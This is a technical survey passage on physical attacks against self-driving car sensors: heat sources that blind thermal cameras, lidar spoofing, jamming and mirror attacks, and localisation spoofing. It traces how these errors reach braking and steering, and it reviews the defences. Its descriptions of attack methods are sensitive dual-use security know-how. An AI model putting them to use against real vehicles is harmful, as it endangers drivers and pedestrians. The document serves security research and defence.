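The real pedestrian is hard to detect only while the heat source is in view, but the false one can persist for minutes afterward, so a car may brake for it far from the site of the attack. The false pedestrian also stays in the same part of the image, so it appears to keep pace with a car travelling at 40 km/h. Software that tracks objects over time might therefore reject it, but the tests covered detectors that process each image separately.

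In a third effect, heat reflects inside the lens and forms a ghost image on the opposite side of the picture. With a stationary camera and a human-shaped heat source 1 m to 2 m away, detectors reported a false pedestrian in 61% to 100% of images. With the camera on a vehicle moving at 2.5 km/h, the rates for the three detectors were 76%, 28% and 24%, so this attack seems much less practical on the road.

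The researchers tested a separate defence for each weakness:

- A modified conversion ignores very hot regions when it sets the contrast. Detection of a stationary pedestrian beside the heat source rose to 96.3% at 20 m and 100% at 10 m.
- A modified recalibration stops updating a pixel whose correction keeps rising. It suppressed the false shape in their test, and a detector still recognised a real person who stood in view for five minutes.
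- A filter dims the point opposite any very hot region. It removed all the ghost images in the test.

The defences perform well against the original attacks. Carlini and colleagues would also want them tested against an attacker who knows their thresholds and tries to stay below them.

Adding an ordinary camera gave only limited protection. Bhupathiraju and colleagues inserted the thermal effects into recorded images and left the matching visible-light images unchanged. Two models that combine both kinds of image still detected ghost pedestrians in up to 98.0% and 91.1% of cases. False shapes from recalibration succeeded less often, in at most 56.4% and 69.7% of cases. One of the models gives priority to thermal data on the assumption that ordinary cameras capture little in poor light.

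Aaryan and Zhou (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, warn that a false heat pattern can determine the combined result if the system trusts thermal detections whenever the ordinary image is dark. Requiring both cameras to agree would reject many false pedestrians, but at night it would also reject real ones that only the thermal camera can see. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as lidar, gives the system more evidence to compare, but Khan and colleagues showed in simulation that an attacker can combine infrared interference with false lidar signals.

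## False and missing points in lidar

A lidar measures distance with its own light, so it doesn't have to match two images as a stereo camera does. However, its receiver also picks up light from other sources, which an attacker can use to add, move or hide points in a scan. A mirror can do much the same by redirecting the lidar's own light.

### Distance from the return time of light

A lidar sends out a short pulse of laser light and measures the time t until the reflection returns. The light covers the distance twice, so

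range = c·t/2

where c is the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond. The reflection from an obstacle 40 m away returns after about 267 nanoseconds. If the return arrives 100 nanoseconds later than that, the point moves 15 m farther away, to 55 m. The error bound of 0.5 m in the braking example corresponds to a timing error of only 3.3 nanoseconds.

The lidar repeats this measurement in thousands of directions, and the resulting points form a point cloud. In each direction, the receiver records incoming light for a short time. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) model a lidar that records for 800 nanoseconds, long enough for a range of 120 m. A processor then picks out a peak in the recorded light, usually the strongest, converts its arrival time into a distance and discards the rest of the recording.

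If an attacker's pulse is stronger than the true reflection, the lidar therefore uses the arrival time of the attacker's pulse. The effect depends on when the pulse arrives and what the lidar is scanning:

- In an empty direction, the pulse adds a point.
- In the direction of an obstacle, it moves the obstacle's point nearer or farther away.
- If the attacker moves all of an obstacle's points far into the distance, or closer than the lidar's minimum range, the obstacle disappears.
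- A rapid stream of pulses scatters the points at random distances, so that no shape remains. This is called *jamming*.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues note in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025) that an attacker who only sends the lidar's pulses back can't create an object closer to the lidar than the attacker is, because the pulses always arrive too late. To create a closer object, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire next, which requires a regular scan pattern.

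### From 200 false points to whole sectors

In 2020, an attacker could control only a small part of a scan. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) could reliably add at most 200 false points, within a horizontal angle of 10°, to a scan from the Velodyne VLP-16, a first-generation lidar with a regular scan pattern.

A real car a few metres ahead produces about 2,000 points. Yet when Sun and colleagues added only 60 false points to recorded scans, three different detectors reported a car in about 80% of cases. The researchers attribute this to how detectors handle occlusion. A car behind another may produce only 60 points because the front car blocks most of the beams. The detectors had learned that a small group of points can be a car, but they didn't check whether anything was blocking the view.

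Sun and colleagues built a program that checks, among other things, for laser beams that pass through the space a solid car would fill. The program cut the attack's success rate to 5.5%, and a redesigned detector that uses the view from the lidar's position cut it to 2.3%. But these figures are for attackers who can fake at most 200 points. The check would probably work less well against an attacker who can falsify every beam in the direction of the false car, because no beams would then appear to pass through it.

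Attackers could soon falsify many more points. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a laser attack that can inject thousands of points in a chosen shape and place. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) puts that attack's maximum at 4,200 points and cites another attack that injected 16,000 using electromagnetic interference. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024 the strongest laser attack could falsify 99% of the points within 83°, or about 7,000 points.

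The effect of such attacks depends on the lidar's generation. In Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, Takami Sato, who worked on the 2024 attack, explains that injecting a chosen pattern works only on first-generation lidars. But the same team hid five real cars from a newer lidar. Nagata and colleagues report that the removal attack can erase almost all points across an 80° sector. At a distance of 20 m, that sector is about 34 m wide, enough to cover every lane of most roads.

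### Random timing and coded pulses

Many newer lidars randomly vary the interval between pulses. An attacker who can't predict the next pulse can't choose where a false point will appear, since a timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves the point by 15 m. This prevents attackers from creating false cars and walls, but they can still jam the lidar, because scattering the points doesn't require knowing the timing.

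Some lidars also code their pulses, a feature that manufacturers call *pulse fingerprinting*. Sato and colleagues found that two such lidars send a pair of pulses for each measurement and keep changing the interval between them. The lidar accepts returning pulses only if the interval between them matches that of the pair it just sent. Earlier jamming attacks got past this check about 2% of the time.

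However, a stream of random pulses sometimes contains the right interval by chance, and a faster stream does so more often. Sato and colleagues therefore designed an attack that concentrates its pulses on the moments when the lidar scans the target object. They tested it in a laboratory on two lidars with coded pulses. Within a window 20° wide and 16° high, it removed 100% of the points from the Hesai AT128 and 96% from the Hesai XT32, while the older attack removed about 20% at most. In a window 60° wide, the new attack removed 90% of the AT128's points but only 38% of the XT32's. In a 15-second outdoor test, it made a detector using XT32 data miss a car 12 m away 98% of the time.

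A more complex code would be harder to match by chance, but it would need more pulses per measurement. The total laser power has to stay safe for people's eyes, and weaker pulses would keep it down but shorten the lidar's range. Manufacturers introduced random timing and coded pulses to stop lidars from interfering with one another, and Sato and colleagues urge them to strengthen both features as defences.

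### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

In earlier physical tests, the target lidar was usually stationary or moved at no more than 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues tested their attacks on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h on a private road. They attacked from the roadside, starting when the car was about 110 m away, and recorded whether a detector using the lidar's data found a pedestrian standing near the lane. They made four runs at each speed.

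The table gives the results at 60 km/h. The researchers attacked the Livox Horizon, a newer lidar, with ordinary jamming. They used the new attack on the AT128, which has coded pulses. The columns without an attack are derived from the detection rates they report.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: missed without attack | Horizon: attack succeeded | AT128: missed without attack | AT128: attack succeeded |
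|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

Sato and colleagues take 20 m as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. A reaction time of half a second adds 8 m, so the car needs to detect the pedestrian from about 28 m away. With the Horizon, the attack would usually prevent this.

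The attack on the AT128 clearly worked beyond 40 m, but the evidence is weaker at close range. Between 20 m and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the attack had no visible effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to scans in which their equipment didn't pick up the lidar's light and the attack didn't start.

They also injected a false wall into the scans of a Velodyne VLP-32c, which has a regular scan pattern. At 60 km/h, the wall had an average of about 250 points at 50 m to 60 m and about 1,000 at 20 m to 30 m. As with road signs, inventing an object is easier than hiding one, because a false wall may cause hard braking after only a few scans.

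No driving software controlled the car in the 60 km/h tests. In separate tests, a self-driving vehicle using a VLP-32c lidar hit an inflatable car at up to 5 km/h and stopped for a false wall at up to 15 km/h.

### Recovering objects from the full light signal

A jammed point cloud looks like random noise, and filtering out stray points can't restore the objects. The true reflections still reach the receiver, but they are usually weaker than the attacker's pulses, so the lidar discards them when it keeps only the strongest peak.

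Yoshida and colleagues recover these reflections from the full recording of the light, called the *waveform*. Many lidars measure several directions at once, and the attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so the same pulses reach all the receivers at the same time. True reflections arrive at different times because the objects are at different distances. A neural network uses this difference to mark the pulses that probably came from the attacker. The software then deletes them and calculates the distance from the strongest remaining peak.

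In simulated attacks based on the nuScenes driving dataset, the method restored about 86% of the points to within 0.5 m of their true distance when the lidar measured five directions at once. Without a defence, about 3% of the points were that accurate. A much simpler method, subtracting the receivers' average signal, raised this to only 38%. When the lidar measured one direction at a time, the network still restored 68% of the points, but object detectors found almost nothing.

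The researchers also tested the method on a real lidar that they had developed with a manufacturer. Although they had trained the network only on simulated attacks, it recovered 92% of the vehicles hidden by jamming in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. The other 27% in the driving tests stayed hidden.

The 0.5 m threshold happens to equal the error bound in the braking example. Even in the simulations, about one point in seven was more than 0.5 m from its true distance, so the method doesn't restore the bound for every point.

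The method also needs access to waveforms, which most commercial lidars don't provide, and a separate program to detect attacks. Yoshida and colleagues cite a detector from *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) that recognises at least 90% of jamming attacks at cruising speed. If the two programs fail independently, with a 90% detection rate and a 73% recovery rate, together they recover about 66% of hidden vehicles. Yoshida and colleagues have not measured how often their method creates false objects in driving. They recommend that a car slow down or move to a safe place once it detects an attack.

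### Mirrors

An attacker can also mislead a lidar by placing flat mirrors beside or on the road, without emitting any light (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025, *Seeing is Deceiving*). Random timing and coded pulses shouldn't help against this attack, because the returning light is the lidar's own.

Suppose a beam hits a mirror, continues to a wall and returns by the same path. The lidar assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so

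measured range = distance to mirror + distance from mirror to wall

If the mirror is 6 m from the lidar and the wall is 5 m from the mirror, a false point appears 11 m away, 5 m behind the mirror. A person looking into the mirror would see the wall's reflection in the same place. If the mirror reflects the beam towards the sky, the lidar may receive no return.

Yahia and colleagues placed a mirror between a stationary car and a traffic cone 4 m ahead to hide the cone from the car's lidar. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at every mirror angle they tested. The mirror redirected the beams to the ground, and the car's Autoware driving software classified their returns as flat road. It therefore marked the area as free, although both the cone and the mirror stood there.

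Several mirrors placed at a corner created a false object. Autoware's detector classified it as a car with 65% confidence when the arrangement was medium-sized and 74% when it was larger. A self-driving car travelling at 8 km/h stopped for the false object. Depending on the mirrors' angle, the object appeared either well before the turn or only when the car was a few metres away, and in the latter case the car braked very abruptly.

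Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera as a defence. It showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on the warmer road and nothing unusual where the lidar reported the false car. However, temperature differences can be small in hot weather, and thermal cameras may lack the resolution to show a small or distant mirror. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that an attacker can also mislead a thermal camera with a heat source. Another proposed defence is software that flags any object reported by only one type of sensor. Adding more lidars would probably help less because, according to Sato and colleagues, a car's lidars usually scan separate areas to avoid interfering with each other.

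### How current detectors respond

Most lidar attacks were tested on detectors that are now several years old. Zhang and colleagues therefore built ATLAS, a benchmark that adds simulated attacks to 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. Each drive lasts about 20 seconds, and the attacks switch on and off every 3.2 seconds. Six of its twelve versions contain false cars made of 100 to 1,000 points, and the other six remove points from a sector 10° to 60° wide around a real vehicle.

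They tested nine detectors, and the table shows four of them. The score on ordinary data is mean average precision, which has a maximum of 100. The false-car column gives results for the hardest setting, a stationary false car made of 500 to 1,000 points.

| Detector | Input | Score on ordinary data | False car accepted | Real vehicle hidden, 20° sector | Real vehicle hidden, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
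| CenterPoint | one scan | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | lidar and camera | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| MSF-8f | eight scans | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Removing points in a 20° sector succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases across all nine detectors, and attacks using the hardest false cars succeeded in 32% to 54%. Removal was less effective in the wider sector because the simulated attack removed only 90% of the points there, compared with all of them at 20°. Adding a camera didn't protect LoGoNet from either attack.

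Detectors that performed better on ordinary data were more resistant to removal attacks but accepted more false cars. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they accepted more false cars because of a common training method, in which engineers copy the lidar points of a car from one recording into another to give the detector more examples. The result looks much like an injection attack, so a detector trained this way may learn to accept cars that don't fit the scene.

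Their main evidence for this explanation is indirect. They added a memory module that compares each new scan with the objects it expects to find. The module reduced the success rate of removal attacks from 87% to 82% in a 60° sector but made no real difference in a 20° sector. Attacks that added false cars succeeded more often with the module in five of the six settings. These results fit the explanation, but training the same detectors without copied cars would be a more direct test.

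Detectors that combine several scans rely mostly on the newest one. When Zhang and colleagues removed points across 40° from one scan, a version of CenterPoint that uses four scans missed the vehicle about 47% of the time. With all four scans falsified, the miss rate was about 90%. It fell to about 15% as soon as the newest scan was clean, although the other three were still falsified. The detector therefore recovers quickly after an attack, but the older scans give little protection during one.

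The benchmark's removal rates may be somewhat too high and its injection rates too low because of how Zhang and colleagues count successes. They include only scans in which the simulated removal attack starts. They also count a real vehicle as hidden if the detector finds it but places its box too inaccurately, and a false car as accepted only if its box is accurate. They took the removal strengths from measurements by Sato and colleagues, but have not yet checked the benchmark's rankings against attacks on real lidars.

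### Why a distance bound misses a missing object

Suppose five vehicles surround a car. The perception software finds four of them and estimates each distance to within 0.1 m, but jamming hides the fifth. The four reported distances still satisfy an error bound of 0.5 m. If a designer computes the bound γ only from vehicles that the software found, γ will be small and will appear to hold during the attack.

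One could apply the bound to each laser beam instead. If an attacker moves a point from 20 m to 120 m, the 100 m error breaks any useful bound. But if the lidar reports no point for a beam, there is again no error to compute. And in the mirror attack, the points that replace the cone look like ordinary points on the road.

An object also goes missing abruptly, rather than through an error that gradually grows past γ. Sato and colleagues found that a detector generally kept finding the pedestrian until about 95% of the pedestrian's points were missing. The estimated position may be fairly accurate until then, but afterwards there is no estimate for a safety margin to correct.

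A proof therefore needs a separate assumption about missing objects. As with misread signs, a miss rate measured on ordinary drives wouldn't cover an attack. The car could instead treat any direction without a trustworthy measurement as blocked. That would be safer against jamming, which leaves a recognisable random pattern, but it would let an attacker stop the car at will. It also wouldn't help against a mirror that makes the lidar report a clear road.

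### Errors in the car's own position

Many self-driving cars also use lidar to work out where they are, a task called *localisation*. Errors in the car's position are measured in metres, so a designer can compare them with γ. According to figures that Nagata and colleagues cite, a sideways error of 0.29 m on a local road or 0.74 m on a motorway is enough for a car to touch the lane line.

The usual method is *scan matching*. The software compares the points pᵢ of a new scan with the nearest points qᵢ of an earlier scan or a map. It then looks for the movement T, a shift and a rotation, that makes the total mismatch as small as possible. In its simplest form, the mismatch is

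Σ ‖T(pᵢ) − qᵢ‖²

False points pull the result towards the wrong movement, and the strength of the pull depends on the surroundings. On a road between two long, smooth walls, the walls fix the car's sideways position but say almost nothing about how far along the road it is. Suppose that only 100 points, from a single signpost, fix the position along the road. An attacker adds 300 points that fit best if the car is 0.2 m farther along. The best match is then a weighted average, with an error of

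300 × 0.2 / (100 + 300) = 0.15 m

In a street with many doorways and corners, 2,700 real points might fix the same position. The error would then be 300 × 0.2 / 3,000 = 0.02 m.

SLAMSpoof exploits places where a few features determine the match. Nagata and colleagues tested it outdoors on a ground vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar and no other localisation sensors. They don't report the vehicle's speed. They compared the estimated path under attack with the path without one and found these average errors (root mean square):

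| Localisation method | Removing points | Injecting a false wall |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

All of these errors are far larger than the distance to a lane line. The smallest occurred with hdl_localization, the only one of the three that compares scans with a map made in advance. In simulations, injection had usually caused larger errors than removal. The researchers think the order changed in the physical tests because their equipment could falsify only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

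In simulations, the average error rose from 1.1 m to 14.1 m for removal attacks and from 0.7 m to 11.0 m for injection attacks when the attacker chose the place deliberately instead of at random. A designer who measured errors under randomly placed attacks would therefore get a bound that is much too small for an attacker who chooses the place.

### How small mismatches add up

Buildings and corners usually protect scan matching from this kind of attack. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame that protection by moving the false points from scan to scan. Scan-matching software ignores pairs of points that are too far apart, so each step is small enough for the software to accept. The shape formed by the false points also pulls the match in one consistent direction.

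The error can then build up even though each scan looks plausible. At 50 km/h and ten scans per second, a car moves about 1.4 m between scans, so an error of 2 cm per scan is only about 1.4% of the measured movement. Errors in random directions along one line would typically add up to about 0.25 m after 15 seconds, while errors that all point the same way would add up to 3 m. A sideways error building up this way would reach the lane line on a local road in about 1.5 seconds.

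A bound on the error of each scan therefore doesn't by itself keep the car's position error small. If the error per scan is at most γ, the position error after n scans can reach n·γ unless another source, such as a map or satellite position, corrects it. For ordinary runs, a designer can avoid this problem by measuring the position error over each complete run.

Nagata and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 m. In simulations on recorded drives, the moving points succeeded in 87.2% of cases and a stationary false wall in 22.8%. The real tests took place indoors with a VLP-16 and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The VLP-16 was moving, but the researchers don't give a speed. The attack succeeded almost every time against all three localisation methods. These results come from running the software 100 times on each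 set of recorded data with different random starting values, not from 100 separate attacks.

Two of those methods, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine lidar with inertial data. The earlier SLAMSpoof paper suggested that this combination might resist attacks, but the newer results show that it isn't enough if the software still relies on the lidar during an attack. The attack requires a predictable scan pattern, so random timing or coded pulses may stop it.

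### Checking lidar against inertial sensors

Nagata and colleagues propose a defence that keeps the two sources separate. Light can't affect an inertial sensor or a sensor that counts wheel turns, so the software calculates the car's movement from those sensors alone and compares it with the movement estimated from lidar. The comparison gives a score

D = w₁ × difference in direction + w₂ × difference in speed

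where the weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each difference. If D exceeds a threshold, the software discards the lidar estimate and continues with inertial data. After the attack, it restarts scan matching from a clean state.

In simulations of D-SLAMSpoof on two test routes, 96% of the method's alarms were correct (precision), and it detected 97% of the errors caused by attacks (recall). It also prevented the sharp growth in position error that occurred without it.

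The researchers tuned the weights and threshold on simulated attacks, and they say it is hard to find good values for an unknown route. The threshold can't be zero because inertial estimates drift over time, so an attacker who kept the difference below the threshold would not trigger an alarm.

The restart can also add an error, because the method connects the paths before and after the attack by assuming that the vehicle kept a constant velocity in between. If a car brakes at 2 m/s² for three seconds during that interval, it travels 9 m less than it would at constant velocity. A map or another independent position measurement could correct the error, but the car would need this correction before relying on its estimated position again.

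## From a false measurement to an unsafe action

A false measurement harms someone only if it changes what the car does. A typical self-driving system detects objects, tracks them over time, combines data from several sensors, predicts how other road users will move, plans a path and controls the car. An error can disappear or grow at any of these stages, so an attack's success rate against a detector alone may overstate or understate the danger.

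### A braking example

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers

15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m before the brakes act

15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking

so it needs 26.25 m to stop. A controller built for an error bound γ of 1 m brakes when the estimated distance falls to 27.25 m. The true distance is then at least 26.25 m, and the car stops in time.

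Now suppose an attack makes the obstacle seem 10 m too far away. The 10 m is an illustration, not a measurement. The estimate reaches 27.25 m when the true distance is only 17.25 m. After the delay 9.75 m remain, and the car hits the obstacle at

√(15² − 2 × 6 × 9.75) = √108 ≈ 10.4 m/s

or about 37 km/h.

If the error e exceeds γ, the car is e − γ metres short of the distance it needs to stop. If it starts braking with deceleration a before it reaches the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2a(e − γ)).

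| Error | True distance when the controller reacts | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 26.25 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 25.25 m | 3.5 m/s |
| 5 m | 22.25 m | 6.9 m/s |
| 10 m | 17.25 m | 10.4 m/s |
| 19.75 m | 7.5 m | 15 m/s |

Impact speed rises fastest just after the error exceeds the bound. The first metre of error beyond the bound adds as much speed as an increase in error from 5 m to 10 m.

To delay braking by the full 10 m, the attack must also sustain the error while the car covers that distance, which takes 0.67 s, or about seven images at ten images a second. If the attack fails before then, the car starts to brake earlier. An error in a single image would delay braking by at most 1.5 m, and the margin would cover 1 m of that.

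### Paths from the sensor to a collision

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) reviews 121 papers and presents a graph for each attack. Each graph traces a physical attack, such as a patch or a laser, through errors in the car's components to a physical consequence, such as a collision. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to pass on. Two experts drew each graph separately, then settled their differences.

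Most of the conditions concern how precisely the attacker controls the error, how long it lasts, how close to the car it appears, and whether other sensors contradict it. These are some of the paths:

| Path | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Hidden obstacle → no braking → collision | The obstacle is close, the attack works in nearly every frame, and the attacked sensor dominates the combined result |
| False obstacle in lidar data → braking | The false obstacle is close and lasts for several frames, and lidar dominates |
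| Misread sign → broken traffic rule | The attack works in nearly every frame, no map contradicts it, and the traffic situation makes the sign matter |
| Shifted detections → wrong track → wrong prediction → braking or collision | The attacker controls the shift precisely over several frames, and the car relies on cameras alone |
| False satellite position → car leaves the road | The false position lasts, is large, and dominates the other position sources |

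An attacker can use a false car made of lidar points to cause hard braking in two ways. The direct way is to place the false car right in front of the victim. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this difficult at distances under 5 m, because a real car at that range returns a dense cloud of points. The indirect way is to create a moving false car at medium range and keep it there long enough for the software to track it. If the prediction software then forecasts that the false car will cut in, the victim may brake hard even though the false car was never close.

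The graphs are qualitative. They show that an attack path exists and what could block it, but not how often the attack succeeds. Of the fifteen vehicle security specialists who reviewed them, only 53% thought the graphs represented uncertainty well enough.

### What tracking absorbs

Detectors sometimes miss objects even without an attack, so a tracker doesn't drop an object after one miss. It starts a track after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, these numbers are 4 and 6.

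Suppose an attack hides a sign from the detector in 60% of images, independently each time. The probability that it hides the sign in six particular images in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. At 90% per image, the probability is 53%. An attack that fools the detector in most images may therefore seldom cause the tracker to delete a track.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from a detector make a car run them. They printed full-size signs carrying published attack patterns, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then deleted detections at those rates in a driving simulator, where a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers drove the car at 40 to 56 km/h. They ran each combination ten times, and none of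 the five pairings of attack and detector made the car run the stop sign, although the strongest attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector.

That 71.2% overstates the sticker's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 m this detector never found the unaltered sign either. Its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged the same way, was 66.4%, so the sticker added only about five percentage points.

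In another pairing, the attack affected detection, but not at the distances that mattered for braking. At 48 km/h the car needed about 15 m to brake, and between 15 m and 20 m the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of images, so the car was already tracking the sign when it had to start braking.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. The original methods optimised a pattern equally for all sizes at which the sign might appear in the image. They excluded distances at which the car can no longer stop or the detector can't yet detect the sign, then weighted each remaining size by how often it occurs during a real approach. The table shows how often the car then ran the stop sign. YOLO is a widely used family of detectors, and RP2 and FTE are two of the sticker attacks later tested on production cars.

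| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 40 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 40 km/h | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 48 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 40 km/h | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 48 km/h | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 56 km/h | 0% | 100% |

The 10% required a further adjustment to the pattern. The weighting alone raised the average violation rate to 20%, and the restricted range alone raised it to 28%. Together they raised it to about 70%.

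Even the original attacks could cause harm under some conditions. At 56 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop, and one that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36 m. The second car must detect the sign from much farther away, where hiding it is easier. With the gentler braking, the original FTE attack succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another published driving system. It never succeeded with the harder braking.

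The result for stop signs also doesn't hold for people. When the pedestrian wore a T-shirt printed with an existing attack pattern, the simulated car hit them in 47% of runs on average. Redesigning the attack raised this to 82%. No runs used an ordinary T-shirt for comparison, so some of the 47% may come from ordinary detector failures.

The simulation may have underestimated the attack because it deleted detections independently, whereas a real sticker tends to succeed several times in a row. On the other hand, a tracker typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds, while most of the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested a year later kept signs in memory for much longer.

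### How tracking and prediction enlarge an error

The memory that lets a tracker follow an object through a few missed detections can also preserve an error. If an attack shifts the object's detected position in the same direction over several frames, the tracker can follow a path that the object never took. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe attacks that need only a few such frames, after which the false track continues without further interference.

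Prediction can enlarge a small position error because it extrapolates from speed. Suppose the error in a neighbouring car's sideways position grows by 0.1 m per scan for five scans, at ten scans a second. The position error reaches 0.5 m, but it also produces an error of 1 m/s in the estimated sideways speed. A forecast three seconds ahead is then wrong by a further 3 m, enough to place the neighbouring car in the automated car's lane, even though the position error stayed within a bound of 0.5 m.

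*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) measured how false perception data affects driving in a closed-loop simulation. Two cars shared their perception data, and one sent false data that changed the reported positions by at most 0.5 m. The other car braked needlessly on 9 of 12 roads. In a second scenario, a stopped vehicle slightly blocked the lane, and the false data made it appear to be outside the lane. The car braked late in 4 of 10 cases, when the time left before a collision had fallen from 2.6 s to less than 1.5 s. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 s left. The attacker was a cooperating vehicle, so the study doesn't show that someone at the roadside could produce the same errors through a sensor.

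Details of the software can stop such errors. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may not predict the movement of very slow objects at all. Researchers have attacked its prediction network, but Apollo uses that neural network only if the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, the lane largely determines the forecast. An attack that works on the network in isolation may therefore never affect the car's plan.

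### What sensor fusion absorbs, and what remains untested

Combining data from several sensors, known as fusion, can cancel an error in one of them. If an attacker deletes an obstacle from the lidar data, the camera may still show it. However, Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against a system with fusion. Nobody knows how much fusion would reduce the reported effects of the other 55.

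Fusion doesn't guarantee protection either, as the tests on thermal cameras and lidar showed. It also requires inputs that describe the same moment, so a delay in one of them can cause errors.

The review lists twelve threats that it considers largely unexplored. Several combine sensors, such as simultaneous attacks on camera and lidar, or on satellite positioning and inertial sensors. Others use a sensor attack to exploit a weakness in planning, for example by placing a false object beside the road where it makes the car stop, or chain several attacks to keep a car stuck at a junction. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tried three of the twelve on recorded data from nuScenes:

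- They switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second the tracker had discarded the car's history, and the software made no prediction for it.
- They delayed the lidar data by one second. The fused detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead.
- They shifted the car's own estimated position by less than 1 m. The software then predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

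All three trials inserted the error directly into the software, without a sensor attack. They used recorded data, so nothing could react to the error. The trials therefore establish that the middle of each path exists, but they provide little evidence about its beginning, where an attack causes the error, or its end, where the error leads to an unsafe action.

### Planning and control

The last stages of a driving system can override a false command. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three complete driving systems from a public competition by placing patches on the road in the CARLA simulator. The attacker knew the neural network but not the rest of the system.

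Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three systems. Patches designed to steer it off course misled the neural networks but didn't move the cars out of their lanes. In two of the systems, a rule compares the network's planned path with the next point on a satellite-navigation route, and the car follows the route if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched this rule off in one system, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. In the other, the attack failed even with the rule off, probably because the steering controller smoothed out the false command. The researchers calculate that the rule makes steering attacks on the first system impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

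The rule is a good defence against one path to an unsafe action, but it protects the car only while the satellite position is correct. It does not help with other paths, such as those involving an obstacle in the lane.

Some newer driving systems replace much of this chain with a single large model. Zhang, Luo and colleagues exclude this design from their review. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop attacks that altered the planned path in 72% of cases for one such model and 48% for another.

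### Safety controllers fed with false objects

Emergency braking is supposed to catch errors from earlier stages, but it relies on the same perception. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) examines two simple controllers in a simulator. One brakes hard when the estimated time to a collision falls below 1.2 s. The other, an adaptive cruise control, keeps a gap of at least 1.8 s to the car ahead.

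The simulated car used lidar, a neural-network detector and a tracker. The researchers changed the detector's output in four ways, modelled on the effects of known attacks, rather than simulating the attacks themselves. They did this in scenarios such as motorway driving, stop-and-go traffic and another car cutting in. In 720 runs without these changes, they report no collisions in the main scenarios.

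| Injected error | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A real obstacle disappears for more than 0.4 s | Collisions in 27.3% of motorway runs; braking starts 0.6 s late on average |
| A false obstacle appears | Emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs |
| Distances are 20% too long | Braking starts 0.5 s late on average; less than 1 s from a collision in 18.7% of runs |
| An object flickers in and out | Repeated switching between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

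The collisions happened because the controller treated the hidden vehicle as new when it reappeared and began its assessment again. In the braking example, a delay of 0.6 s adds 9 m to the stopping distance. The margin covers only 1 m of this, so the car hits the obstacle at 9.8 m/s. The controller worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that objects don't vanish for half a second. In road tests by Sato and colleagues, a physical jamming attack hid a pedestrian from a car travelling at 60 km/h for more than two seconds.

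The flickering errors are a different problem because each one may be small. If an estimate hovers around the braking threshold, a tiny change switches the brakes on or off, even when the size of the error is limited.

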